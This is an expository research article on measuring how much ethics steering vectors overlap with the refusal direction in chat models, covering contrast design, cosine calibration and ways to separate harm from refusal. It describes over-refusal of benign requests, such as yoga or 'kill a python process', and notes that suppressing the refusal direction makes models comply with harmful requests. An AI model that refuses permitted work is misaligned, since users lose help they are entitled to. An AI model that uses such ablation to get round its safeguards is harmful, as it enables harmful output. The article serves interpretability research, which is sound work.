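# How much of an ethics steering vector is refusal: measuring the overlap between moral directions and the refusal direction in chat models

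## Moral directions, the refusal direction and the question of overlap

An ethics steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a chat model's internal state while it runs, to try to make its answers more ethical. Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to refuse requests the developers consider harmful. Researchers can also add a refusal vector, which makes the model decline requests it would normally answer. If the two vectors are similar enough, someone trying to make a model more ethical may mostly be making it refuse. Researchers can measure this similarity, but the measurement is easier to get wrong than it looks.

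### The residual stream, directions and steering

Nearly all chat models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. The list starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it and adds its output, which stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it.

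The individual numbers in the list don't necessarily mean anything. If you rotated the whole stream, along with the weights that read from and write to it, the model's behavior would be unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the residual stream chosen so that texts with more of some property land further along them.

The usual way to find one is difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of texts A that have the property and a contrasting set B that lack it, records the activations (the values the residual stream takes), and subtracts one average from the other:

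$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the activation on text x at one chosen layer and token position. Researchers often rescale v to length 1, since for many purposes only its direction matters.

In one moral contrast, of the kind that Reblitz-Richardson (2026) uses as an illustration in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the moral text describes a woman giving back the extra change a cashier handed her by mistake. In the neutral text, she counts her change before leaving the shop. In a toy model with only three numbers per token, the moral texts might average (1, 5, 6) over many such examples, and the neutral ones (1, 2, 2). The difference is (0, 3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit-length direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The first number is zero because its average is the same in both sets.

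Steering means adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model processes another prompt. For example, if a new prompt gives the activations (2, 1, 0), adding five times the unit direction changes them to (2, 4, 4). Later layers process the added part as they would the output of an earlier layer. The arithmetic is the same in real models, but with thousands of numbers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models. Steering with these vectors shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways.

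Most of the trouble with ethics vectors comes from the subtraction, which keeps every average difference between the two sets, intended or not. If the moral texts also happen to mention more people in distress, distress goes into the vector too. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. For each vector, they contrasted an instruction to apply the framework with a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. Asking for a framework in the prompt raised its score and lowered its rival's in all three models they tried. The vectors moved both scores alike, and the "Kantian" and "utilitarian" vectors often produced the same answer word for word. Most of what the contrast varied was the request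 to apply some ethical framework, and that is what the vectors carried, despite their names.

### The refusal direction

The best-known direction in this area comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 chat models with publicly available weights. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in means between activations on 128 harmful instructions from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They read the activations at the tokens that follow the user's instruction in the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message stops and the model's reply begins. Researchers today usually read the refusal direction at the last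 of these tokens, called the decision token. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate direction, and for each model Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on instructions they had set aside.

The researchers then found that adding the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and that suppressing it made them refuse harmful ones far less. So one direction per model was enough to cause refusal, and refusal depended on it. The effect of adding the direction matters most for ethics vectors, as an example from Gemma 7B shows. Researchers asked the model for three benefits of yoga for physical health. With the refusal direction added, it refused, stating that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The model gave the kind of reason that usually accompanies a refusal, although nobody had steered it toward an opinion about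 yoga.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction is still enough to control refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. However, controlling refusals that come from an instruction to decline everything takes more than five dimensions.

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, rather than refused with answered ones. Their models refused nearly all the harmful instructions, so the two contrasts were almost the same. They would differ more in a model that refuses less reliably. The term "refusal direction" properly means the direction that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers.

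### Moral content, harm and judgment

Three other kinds of direction are described as ethical or moral, and an ethics vector could in principle consist of any of them.

Moral-content directions separate morally loaded text from neutral text, as in the example of the cashier's change. Reblitz-Richardson builds three, one each from short moral stories, fables and everyday moral statements, and averages the activations over the tokens of the text itself. These directions could coincide with the refusal direction because much of what chat models refuse, such as fraud or cruelty, is morally loaded. But a story about a cashier's honesty contains nothing to refuse, so the directions may also differ.

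The harm direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them. Reblitz-Richardson's illustrations include a request for help embezzling from an employer, paired with a request for help handling the employer's money honestly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read the harm direction at the last token of the user's instruction, before the template tokens where refusal shows most clearly, and conclude that models represent the two separately. Harm and refusal could coincide because developers train models to refuse exactly the harmful requests, but they differ whenever a model refuses a harmless one. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of such over-refusal in audio models, gives the example of a model that won't explain "how to kill a python process" (how to stop a running program) because of the word "kill".

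The judgment direction separates activations just before an approving verdict from those just before a disapproving one. Reblitz-Richardson reads it at the decision token, where refusal is also read. An overlap would make sense if condemning an act and declining a request were both forms of a general "no". However, a model can condemn an act without declining the request, as when it calls a fictional theft wrong but still edits the chapter in which it happens.

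There is good evidence that models keep moral content apart from judgment. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved a moral standard and others involved prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. In 14 models they located the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that shift a moral verdict. Those heads also shift every other kind of verdict. Their share of the effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other normative pairs when the phrases ended in "is morally", and 0.90 times without the word "morally".

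Yet the same models could tell which standard was at stake. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they gave the human annotators' answer the highest probability 81 to 92% of the time. In most of the eight models that Liga and colleagues examined further, removing the information about the standard weakened moral verdicts by only a few per cent. So the models represent whether something is a moral matter, but that information has only a small effect on whether they call it good or bad. Many of the finer-grained features that had looked moral responded mainly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt, so an ethics vector built from prompts full of moral vocabulary may partly reflect the vocabulary itself. These results don't bear directly on refusal, because Liga and colleagues ran their instruction-tuned models on plain text, without the chat template.

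### Two readings of a lecture

Suppose a landlord asks a chat model to draft a firm letter to a tenant who is two weeks late with the rent. Without steering, the model writes the letter. When a researcher adds an ethics vector, the model replies that it cannot help put pressure on a tenant, that housing is a basic need, and that the landlord might reflect on the imbalance of power between them.

The vector may carry moral content, so that the tenant's interests weigh more heavily in the model's processing than before and the model refuses, however clumsily, as a result. Or it may carry refusal, in which case the model would have declined a question about yoga just as readily, and its refusal mentions housing and power only because the subject is rent. The reply could be the same, word for word, in both cases. The researcher might report a success in the first case, but in the second the vector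 has only made the model less useful.

Several findings make the second reading plausible. Refusals that researchers induce artificially tend to sound ethical. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that a push along the refusal direction can make a model turn down benign requests "citing ethical concerns". *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) runs a refusal steering vector through the last step of a model, which turns activations into words, and finds that the words the vector favors most include "illegal", "unethical" and "prohibited", along with "ethical" and "lawful". This list is only a hint, because it shows which words the vector would make the model more likely to write, but little about what the layers before that last step do with the vector.

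Vectors with no obvious connection to refusal can also overlap with the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness partly align with the refusal direction or against it. In five of six models, the degree of alignment predicted how each vector changed the model's safety behavior. Overlap seems more likely for an ethics vector than for these traits.

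In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured how far steering one behavior disturbs others in three models. They found that interventions against refusal frequently lowered scores on a test of commonsense morality, by as much as 26%. They present this as a description and offer no mechanism. The drop could come from a shared direction or from general damage to the model.

A researcher also has to allow for refusals that steering did not cause. Small open models sometimes decline a benign request because of a single word in it, a problem that *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tries to diagnose. Without an unsteered run for comparison, a researcher can't tell whether the vector caused the landlord's sermon.

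### From the question to a measurement

The basic measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they point in opposite directions. A refusal direction and an ethics vector that share a great deal could have a negative cosine, because the refusal direction points from harmless requests toward harmful ones, while the ethics vector may point from bad conduct toward good.

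The first step is to build the directions, because the choice of texts determines what they can contain. Researchers can then compute the overlap between them, which needs calibrating before anyone interprets it. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six ways in which such measurements fail, each of which produces a plausible number instead of an error. A cosine of 0.3 might be remarkable in one part of a model and ordinary in another. To tell which, a researcher needs to measure the overlap between unrelated directions at the same place in the model, and also between directions that are both moral by construction.

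Even a well-calibrated measure of overlap cannot show which of the two readings is correct. Two directions can share a component that no later layer uses, and a vector with no refusal component could still make a model refuse if moral content triggers refusal in later layers. The angle between the vectors does not distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to change the activations and measure the downstream effects.

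## Choosing the contrast that defines the ethics vector

Researchers have built vectors they call moral or ethical from at least four kinds of contrast: moral stories against neutral ones, texts about one moral concern against texts about something else, good deeds against bad ones, and approving verdicts against disapproving ones. These vectors are different objects. How much refusal each can contain depends on the texts, and the definition of difference in means shows why. If r is the refusal direction, rescaled to length 1, then the part of an ethics vector v that lies along r is

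$$r \cdot v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} r \cdot h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} r \cdot h(x)$$

Here r · h(x) is the position of text x along the refusal direction, calculated by multiplying r and h(x) entry by entry and adding the products. The ethics vector's refusal component is the difference between the average positions of its two sets of texts along that direction. For example, if texts about bad deeds average 2 and texts about good deeds average 0.5, a good-minus-bad vector has a refusal component of -1.5, whatever the researcher wanted to capture. If both sets average 2, the component is zero, even if every text describes a crime.

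### Moral stories against neutral ones

Reblitz-Richardson takes his three moral-content directions from a set of fables, the Moral Stories dataset and the commonsense part of the ETHICS dataset. In his example for Moral Stories, a driver notices that a cyclist has fallen and stops to help her. In the neutral version, he slows down and waits for the light to change. In the fable example, a greedy dog snaps at its reflection to get a second bone and loses the one it had. The neutral version has the dog trot home with its bone.

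The moral side of the contrast includes both the driver, who behaves well, and the dog, which behaves badly. The direction therefore tracks whether a text is morally loaded, and adding it to the activations should push a model toward moral subject matter more than toward virtue. Neither side contains anything to refuse, but the direction could still include some refusal if the moral texts mention more harm than the other texts do.

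The directions from the three sources are related but distinct. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the fables direction has a cosine of 0.53 with a pooled moral direction, and the ETHICS direction has a cosine of 0.36. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the source directions have cosines of 0.46 to 0.66. Reblitz-Richardson uses the three-dimensional space that the directions span as his moral subspace, so a quirk of one dataset, such as the style of the fables, affects only one dimension.

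Because the datasets are public, a model might have memorized them. He therefore checked whether the moral direction separates moral from neutral texts equally well when they are paraphrased, and it did. Accuracy was 0.677 on paraphrases and 0.667 on originals for Moral Stories, 0.761 and 0.701 for held-out ETHICS items, and 0.967 on both for the fables.

Building a moral subspace without averaging fails, though it is the more obvious method. It involves taking the difference between the two texts of every pair, pooling these differences, and keeping enough dimensions to cover 90% of their variance. This procedure returned 385 of 4,096 dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson writes that the resulting subspace "discriminates nothing", since refusal, a direction for the speaker's persona and random directions all had projection fractions of 0.7 to 0.8 on it.

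The two texts in each pair differ in much besides morality. One text about the driver mentions a fall and a curb, and the other mentions a traffic light. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of this incidental detail, but choosing a subspace by a variance threshold keeps it. In Moral Stories, the one dominant moral direction carries only 7.5% of the variance in the pair differences, so a subspace that covers 90% must consist mostly of other things. (A direction drawn uniformly from all 4,096 dimensions would have a projection fraction of only about 0.31, the square root of 385/4,096. The random directions here were probably drawn to match the spread of real activations.) A researcher who looked only at the refusal figure would have reported a large overlap with ethics, although the refusal direction in OLMo-3 lies almost entirely outside the three-dimensional subspace.

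### One direction per moral foundation

According to moral foundations theory, human moral judgment draws on several innate concerns, each pairing a virtue with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and, in later versions, liberty and oppression. The theory is popular in this field because it gives researchers a short list of directions to look for.

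A "care" direction still needs a contrast. Suppose the care example is a sentence about a man who mocks a stranger's limp. A researcher could contrast it with a sentence about a man who asks a stranger the time, one who eats soup with his fingers at a formal dinner, or one who cheats at cards. With the first contrast, the vector captures wrongdoing in general, morality and cruelty. The second removes rule-breaking as such, and the third removes most of what moral wrongs have in common. If refusal responds to wrongdoing in general, it will enter the vector with the first contrast and largely cancel with the third.

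In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) contrasted moral sentences with neutral ones to build directions for all six foundations in three base models, which are models without chat training. For each foundation, an AI model used handwritten examples to write 40 pairs, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic. He then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction, instead of subtracting averages. In the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, the six directions had a mean cosine with one another of 0.23 to 0.27 across the layers where the estimates were stable. They spanned five effective dimensions, which is the maximum for six directions once their average has been subtracted, so this figure only rules out a single moral direction shared by all six foundations.

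His calibration of the cosine matters more for comparing ethics with refusal. He built directions for six nonmoral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). When he contrasted each concept with its own matched twins, the mean cosine between the directions was 0.013. When he contrasted them all with one shared pool of 40 neutral statements, it rose to 0.53, about twice the figure for the moral foundations. It rose because every direction then had the average of the same texts subtracted from it, which gave them all a common component. A researcher who uses the same everyday instructions as the neutral side of an ethics vector and the harmless side of a refusal vector will likewise find overlap that comes from the shared instructions rather than from ethics or refusal.

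Reblitz-Richardson points out that, even with the matched twins, moral sentences are more emotional than neutral ones. He did not run the control that would separate emotion from moral content, so emotional charge might be what the six foundations share.

The estimation method also matters. At the first layer, difference in means gave a mean cosine of 0.41 between the foundations, compared with 0.22 for the probes, because it keeps more of what the foundations share. The two methods' directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.67 to 0.72 with each other. Changing the texts had a larger effect. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the directions in OLMo-2 7B from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, an independent set of scenarios that psychologists had validated on people. The cosines between the new directions and those from his own sentences were all positive, but ranged from only 0.07 for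 authority to 0.21 for liberty. These estimates are noisy because he had only five vignettes per foundation, but they still show that a vector's label is a poor guide to its direction.

Yu and colleagues made the stricter comparisons, contrasting each of five moral foundations either with the other foundations or with breaches of social convention. They used an AI model to expand the same vignettes to more than 200 scenarios per category, which human experts reviewed, and they read the activations at the last token. The scenarios are similar in length. The five kinds of moral scenario are not all more negative in tone than the breaches of convention, although the authority scenarios are more negative on average and the loyalty scenarios more positive. Tone therefore can't explain what all five vectors share, but it may have influenced some of them.

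To test the vectors on ordinary writing, they used Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all seven base models, the posts for each foundation differed from comparison posts in their position along that foundation's vector, but the separation was modest. For authority, the foundation that separated best, the typical base model placed a labeled post above a comparison post 61% of the time at its best layer (chance is 50%). For loyalty, the figure was 56%. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, labeled posts tended to rank below comparison posts in a third of the layers, averaged over foundations. Instruction tuning cut this to 4%. Anyone who builds such a vector should check its direction at each layer before interpreting the sign of an overlap.

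The directions for loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, so steering toward one may have much the same effect as steering toward the other. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 of the models.

### Good deeds against bad deeds

People who want to make a model more ethical usually have in mind the contrast between good and bad deeds. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used a simple version in *Value Entanglement*, subtracting the average activation on 48 sentences about bad deeds from the average on 48 sentences about good ones. In one of the good sentences, the narrator smuggles clean water into a war zone every night at the risk of being shot. In one of the bad ones, the narrator sets off a nuclear device in an ocean trench to cause a tsunami.

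Their validation is among the most thorough for any of these vectors. They found that the positions of 464 moral scenarios along the vector correlated with ratings people had given the scenarios in earlier studies. Positions along the vector did not correlate with the sizes of animals, the temperatures of US states or the wetness of weather. So the vector tracks how good or bad people find an act. But one of the two sets of sentences that define the vector includes nuclear attacks, so the sets also differ in the kind of harm that chat models learn to refuse. The correlation with moral ratings doesn't measure how much of the vector comes from that difference.

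Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, matched their texts much more closely. They had an AI model use words from moral dictionaries to write a neutral opening with two endings of similar length and structure, one virtuous and one vicious. At an animal shelter, for example, the narrator either shows compassion by volunteering or apathy by ignoring the animals. This produced 4,208 English samples and 11,014 Chinese ones, without large-scale human checking. For each of the five moral foundations, they subtracted the average last-token activation on the vicious endings from the average on the virtuous ones. In Llama-3.1 models, they chose layer 17, where a linear probe was best at sorting English sentences into ten classes (a virtue and a vice for each foundation), with 65.6% accuracy against 10% by chance.

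The shared opening removes differences in topic, but moral vocabulary is still a problem because the instructions required the ending to include a dictionary word such as "compassion".

Hu and colleagues validated the vectors in three ways. Adding a vector made the probe more confident of the matching virtue, and it made the model's sentence completions more virtuous, as judged by GPT-5. They also fed each vector back into a model and asked it to name the moral principle. They count the answers as confirmation, but only some match the intended foundation. The fairness vector produced "Justice" and the care vector produced respect for living beings. But the authority vector also produced "Justice", the loyalty vector produced respect for autonomy, and the sanctity vector produced the principle of doing good. These answers suggest a general idea of ethics at least as much as five separate foundations.

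In the paper's opening diagram, which shows the intended result, an unsteered model refuses to trade a life for money but still dwells on the amount, while the steered model refuses at once. A refusal component in the vector is fine if refusal is the goal, but it is a defect if someone uses the same vector as evidence that the model's morals have improved.

The sign of that component is hard to guess. It would be negative if the vicious endings resemble harmful requests. But many of the sentences are in the first person, and if the model processes them as its own conduct, the virtuous ending may resemble declining to do harm, which would make the component positive. The sign also depends on the dataset, because the vignettes of Yu and colleagues describe violations. A care vector built from them points toward cruelty, whereas the care vector of Hu and colleagues points toward kindness.

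### Approving against disapproving verdicts

For the judgment direction, Reblitz-Richardson compares approving with disapproving verdicts among items with the same correct label. For example, suppose a model reads two stories in which somebody keeps a lost wallet. The dataset labels both wrong, but the model is about to condemn one and excuse the other. Without the same-label restriction, the approved stories would mostly be about good conduct and the condemned ones about bad conduct, and the result would be another good-deeds vector.

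Of the four contrasts, only this one is read at the decision token, as refusal is, so a single cosine can compare the two directions. However, the coming answer, including its wording, already shapes the activations at that token. The direction also may not be specifically moral, because Liga and colleagues found that moral verdicts share a lot with other kinds of verdict. To test this, a researcher could build a direction the same way from verdicts on the quality of a meal and see whether it overlaps with refusal just as much.

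### When the answer format gets into the vector

In 2024, researchers often built vectors from multiple-choice questions, and two studies of Llama 2 chat models from that time show how this can go wrong. Their figures are now of historical interest because the models are old and researchers no longer build refusal directions this way.

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) looked for vectors for a model's representation of its user, for example as curious, altruistic or selfish. They wrote about 100 statements per type, turned each into a question with the options "Yes" and "No", and took the difference between the activations for the two answers. They randomized which option was (A) and which was (B) to keep the letters from affecting the result, but the words "Yes" and "No" still affected it. An altruistic user answers "Yes" to the questions about altruism and "No"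 to those about selfishness, so there were two vectors for nearly the same idea, one for each answer. Vectors for "Yes" answers resembled one another more than they resembled vectors for "No" answers, regardless of their meaning. The pattern was strongest in the middle layers and weakened only slightly after that.

They had also built their refusal vector from Yes/No questions, including one about whether the model sees fit to respond. At layer 13 of Llama 2 13B chat, its cosine with the user vectors averaged 0.59. Some of that similarity almost certainly comes from the shared "Yes" rather than from meaning. When they made one vector for refusing and another for complying, both ending in "Yes", the two had a very high cosine through the early layers. But format can't explain why the cosines with the refusal vector differed so much between user types. The vector for a selfish user reached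 0.88. When the researchers compared only vectors that ended in "Yes", the user types that encourage refusal separated from those that discourage it, starting in the middle layers.

*Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (Lu and Rimsky, 2024) found overlap with the opposite sign. It contrasted stereotyped with anti-stereotyped answers to A/B questions about gender, race and religion. All the resulting bias vectors had negative cosines with the refusal direction in the middle and later layers of Llama 2 7B Chat. The two studies are compatible given whose conduct the texts describe. A selfish user is a reason to refuse, so that vector points toward refusal, whereas a biased answer is something the model would produce instead of refusing, so the bias vector points away from it. By the same logic, an ethics vector that contrasts unbiased with biased answers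 would point toward refusal.

Lu and Rimsky also found that the gender and race vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the chat model, much higher than in the base model. They suggest that chat training may lead a model to group different biases together as topics to refuse. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

A researcher can easily fix the format problem by wording the questions so that the ethical answer is "Yes" half the time, or by using plain statements instead of questions.

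### Other kinds of good

A vector that contrasts good with bad may not distinguish moral goodness from good grammar or high monetary value. Cho and colleagues tested this with sentences about 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral. They wrote each sentence in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so the sentence about donating a kidney appeared in both flawless and terrible English. In another set, they kept the grammar constant and added an irrelevant object, such as a watch, at four prices.

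People's ratings of morality and grammaticality had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B's ratings. On a grammar scale from -10 to 10, the model gave -3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water. Larger commercial models mostly kept grammar separate from morality. The correlation was still 0.40 when Cho and colleagues chose sentences that were equally predictable to the model at every level of grammaticality, so the effect was not just a reaction to unusual text.

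The activations of Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. At layer 21, where the effect peaked, the sentences' positions along the morality vector and a grammaticality vector had a correlation of 0.75. The correlation with positions along the price vector was 0.37 in an early layer and -0.80 in a middle one. A sentence's morality affected its position along the other two vectors, but grammar and price had little effect on its position along the morality vector. These correlations don't measure the angle between the vectors, because even perpendicular vectors can give correlated positions if the texts vary along both at once.

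Base models showed the entanglement too, so refusal training did not create it. It could therefore explain any overlap between an ethics vector and the refusal direction, since the two might share only a general representation of badness. Researchers could test this by building vectors for grammaticality and price from the same model and comparing them with the refusal direction. If the grammaticality vector overlaps with refusal as much as the ethics vector does, the overlap isn't specific to ethics.

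### Which contrast for which question

The right contrast depends on what a researcher wants to learn:

| Question | Contrast | How refusal can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Does refusal involve moral subject matter at all? | Moral stories against their own neutral twins | Only if the moral texts contain more harm |
| Is refusal closer to one moral concern than to others? | One foundation against the other foundations | Through differences in how serious the wrongs are |
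| Will a vector meant to make a model more ethical also change how often it refuses? | Good deeds against bad deeds | Through harm, with a sign that is hard to predict |
| Does declining a request resemble condemning an act? | Approving against disapproving verdicts, with the correct label held constant | Through the wording of the answer |
| Does the model recognize harmful requests? | Harmful requests against harmless ones | Directly, because the model refuses most of one set |

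The last contrast is nearly the one that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction, so using it to define an ethics vector and then measuring that vector's overlap with refusal would be circular. The same problem arises with a contrast between good and bad assistant replies if the good ones are mostly refusals, and with Yes/No questions if the ethical answer is always "No, I won't".

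For the remaining contrasts, the equation at the start of this section gives a quick test. Before building the vector, a researcher can compute each set of texts' average projection onto the refusal direction, at the layer and token where the vector will be read. If the averages differ, the vector will contain a refusal component, and the researcher can often identify which texts are responsible. For instance, if the bad deeds include a few descriptions of bomb-making, the researcher can replace them with acts that are just as wrong but that chat models wouldn't refuse to discuss, such as abandoning a friend in trouble.

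## Building a refusal direction that is not a harm direction

Researchers still commonly build the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues did. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, contrasts 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public safety dataset, with 450 everyday ones from Alpaca. Chat models refuse nearly all of the AdvBench prompts and answer nearly all of the Alpaca ones, so the two sets differ in both harm and refusal. An ethics vector that represents harm may therefore overlap with the resulting direction even if it has nothing to do with refusal.

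A little algebra makes the problem exact. Write μ for the average activation over one kind of request, with H for harmful, L for harmless, R for refused and A for answered. If the model refuses every harmful request in the data and answers every harmless one, the usual direction is

$$\mu_{HR} - \mu_{LA} = (\mu_{HR} - \mu_{HA}) + (\mu_{HA} - \mu_{LA})$$

μ_HA is the average for harmful requests that the model answers. It has to come from other data, but the equation holds for any value of μ_HA because the term cancels. The first bracket is the effect of refusal among harmful requests, and the second is the effect of harm among requests that the model answers.

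Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token, with a refusal bracket of (3, 0) and a harm bracket of (0, 2). The usual direction is their sum, (3, 2). An ethics vector of (0, 1) consists entirely of harm, so its cosine with the refusal bracket is zero, but its cosine with the usual direction is 2/√13, or about 0.55. A researcher with only the usual direction might conclude that the ethics vector was largely refusal. A cosine near zero with the usual direction is less ambiguous, although it could also arise if the vector's harm and refusal components canceled.

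### Four kinds of request

To separate the two, a researcher has to find requests for which harm and refusal come apart. There are four possible combinations:

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Help with embezzling from an employer | Help with writing fake reviews of a rival's restaurant |
| Harmless request | "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?" | Help with a monthly budget |

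The question about leaving a job is a real case, which Zhao and colleagues recorded from Llama 3. The others are illustrations. Subtracting one cell's average from another's gives five useful contrasts:

| Subtraction | What differs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Harm and refusal | An ethics vector could share either |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | Refusal | The refused requests may be more serious, or about other topics |
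| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | Refusal | Examples are scarce and full of alarming words |
| Answered harmful minus answered harmless | Harm | The harmful requests may be mild |
| Refused harmful minus refused harmless | Harm | Refused harmless examples are scarce |

(The remaining pair, answered harmful and refused harmless, sets harm against refusal and isolates neither.)

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) builds its refusal vector from harmful prompts only. The researchers sampled 2,500 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset that covers 14 categories of harm, and split the harmful prompts by whether the unsteered model refused or complied. The refusal vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the chat template. To get models to refuse and then offer a safe alternative, they combined this vector with another for constructive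 replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the refusal vector's strength from 0.5 to 2.0, with the other vector's strength fixed at 1.0, raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 78.1% to 85.4%. So a vector built without harmless requests still controls refusal to some extent.

The idea comes from Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025). *AdaSteer* also built a harm direction from requests that the model had answered, by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Its two directions are the two brackets in the equation above, except that its harm direction points toward harmlessness. A researcher with both directions can measure an ethics vector's overlap with each.

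Neither contrast is perfectly clean, because the harmful requests that models answer are not a random sample. Zhao and colleagues found that their models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench. To get enough answered requests, they used Sorry-Bench, which has 44 classes of harm, including some that models often answer. If a model refuses requests about violence but helps with dubious political campaigning, then the difference between refused and answered requests is partly the difference between violence and campaigning. This difference in topic can affect the result because the harm direction varies by topic. In Qwen2-7B, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of only 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89.

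One remedy is to compare refused and answered requests within each category. Another is to use requests of graded seriousness. Reblitz-Richardson gives an illustrative series that goes in five steps from budgeting a paycheck to laundering money while keeping the wording similar. Requests just above and just below the point where the model starts to refuse should differ little in harm.

Harmless requests that the model refuses would be ideal for isolating refusal, but there are few of them. XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts, and Kwon and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 93.6% of them, which leaves only 16. Reblitz-Richardson used 400 prompts on each side for his refusal direction. He checked its stability by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half and building the direction from each half, which gave a reliability of 0.99. This check is far more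 necessary for a direction built from 16 prompts. XSTest's safe prompts deliberately include words like "strangle", so the comparison set should be XSTest prompts that the model answered rather than ordinary requests.

Subtracting activations on answered requests from those on refused requests may give different directions for harmful and harmless requests. The directions would be the same if the effects of harm and refusal simply added together. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) built a direction from refused harmful and answered harmless requests, and found that refused and answered harmless requests overlapped along it. This might mean that the direction mostly tracked harm. Or a model may refuse harmful requests through one mechanism and requests that only look harmful through another, so that there is no single refusal direction to compare with ethics.

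### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues separated the harm and refusal signals by token position. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared the last token of the user's instruction with the decision token. By the last instruction token, a model has processed everything the user wrote. Only fixed template tokens follow, but the models depend on them to refuse reliably, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

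At each position and layer, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They then took the requests that the models had handled wrongly and measured which average each was closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{HR}) - \cos(h, \mu_{LA})$$

A positive score means the activation h is more like those for refused harmful requests. The misfits help distinguish harm from refusal because their scores should have opposite signs depending on which one the activations reflect. For example, a harmful request that the model answered should score positive if the activations reflect harm and negative if they reflect refusal.

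At the last token of the instruction, requests in all three models mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the decision token, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. This change appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The decision-token result is hard to reconcile with *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, but the two works used different measures. Zhao and colleagues compared whole activations with two averages instead of projecting them onto one direction.

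Zhao and colleagues also averaged the scores over layers to give each request a harm score, from the last token of the instruction, and a refusal score, from the decision token. In Llama 2, the two scores had a fairly strong positive correlation among requests that the model handled correctly. They diverged mostly when the model made a mistake. Harmless requests that it refused had low, typically negative, harm scores, and many harmful requests that it answered had positive ones.

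Choosing the right token is therefore not enough to get a pure refusal signal. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) built directions at the same two positions and found that the refusal reading followed the harm reading. Scores were measured in standard deviations of a large pool of benign prompts. Requests that the model refused scored 6.3 to 8.3 on the refusal direction, so the direction clearly registers refusal, but requests that the model answered also scored well above zero, at 2.5 to 3.1.

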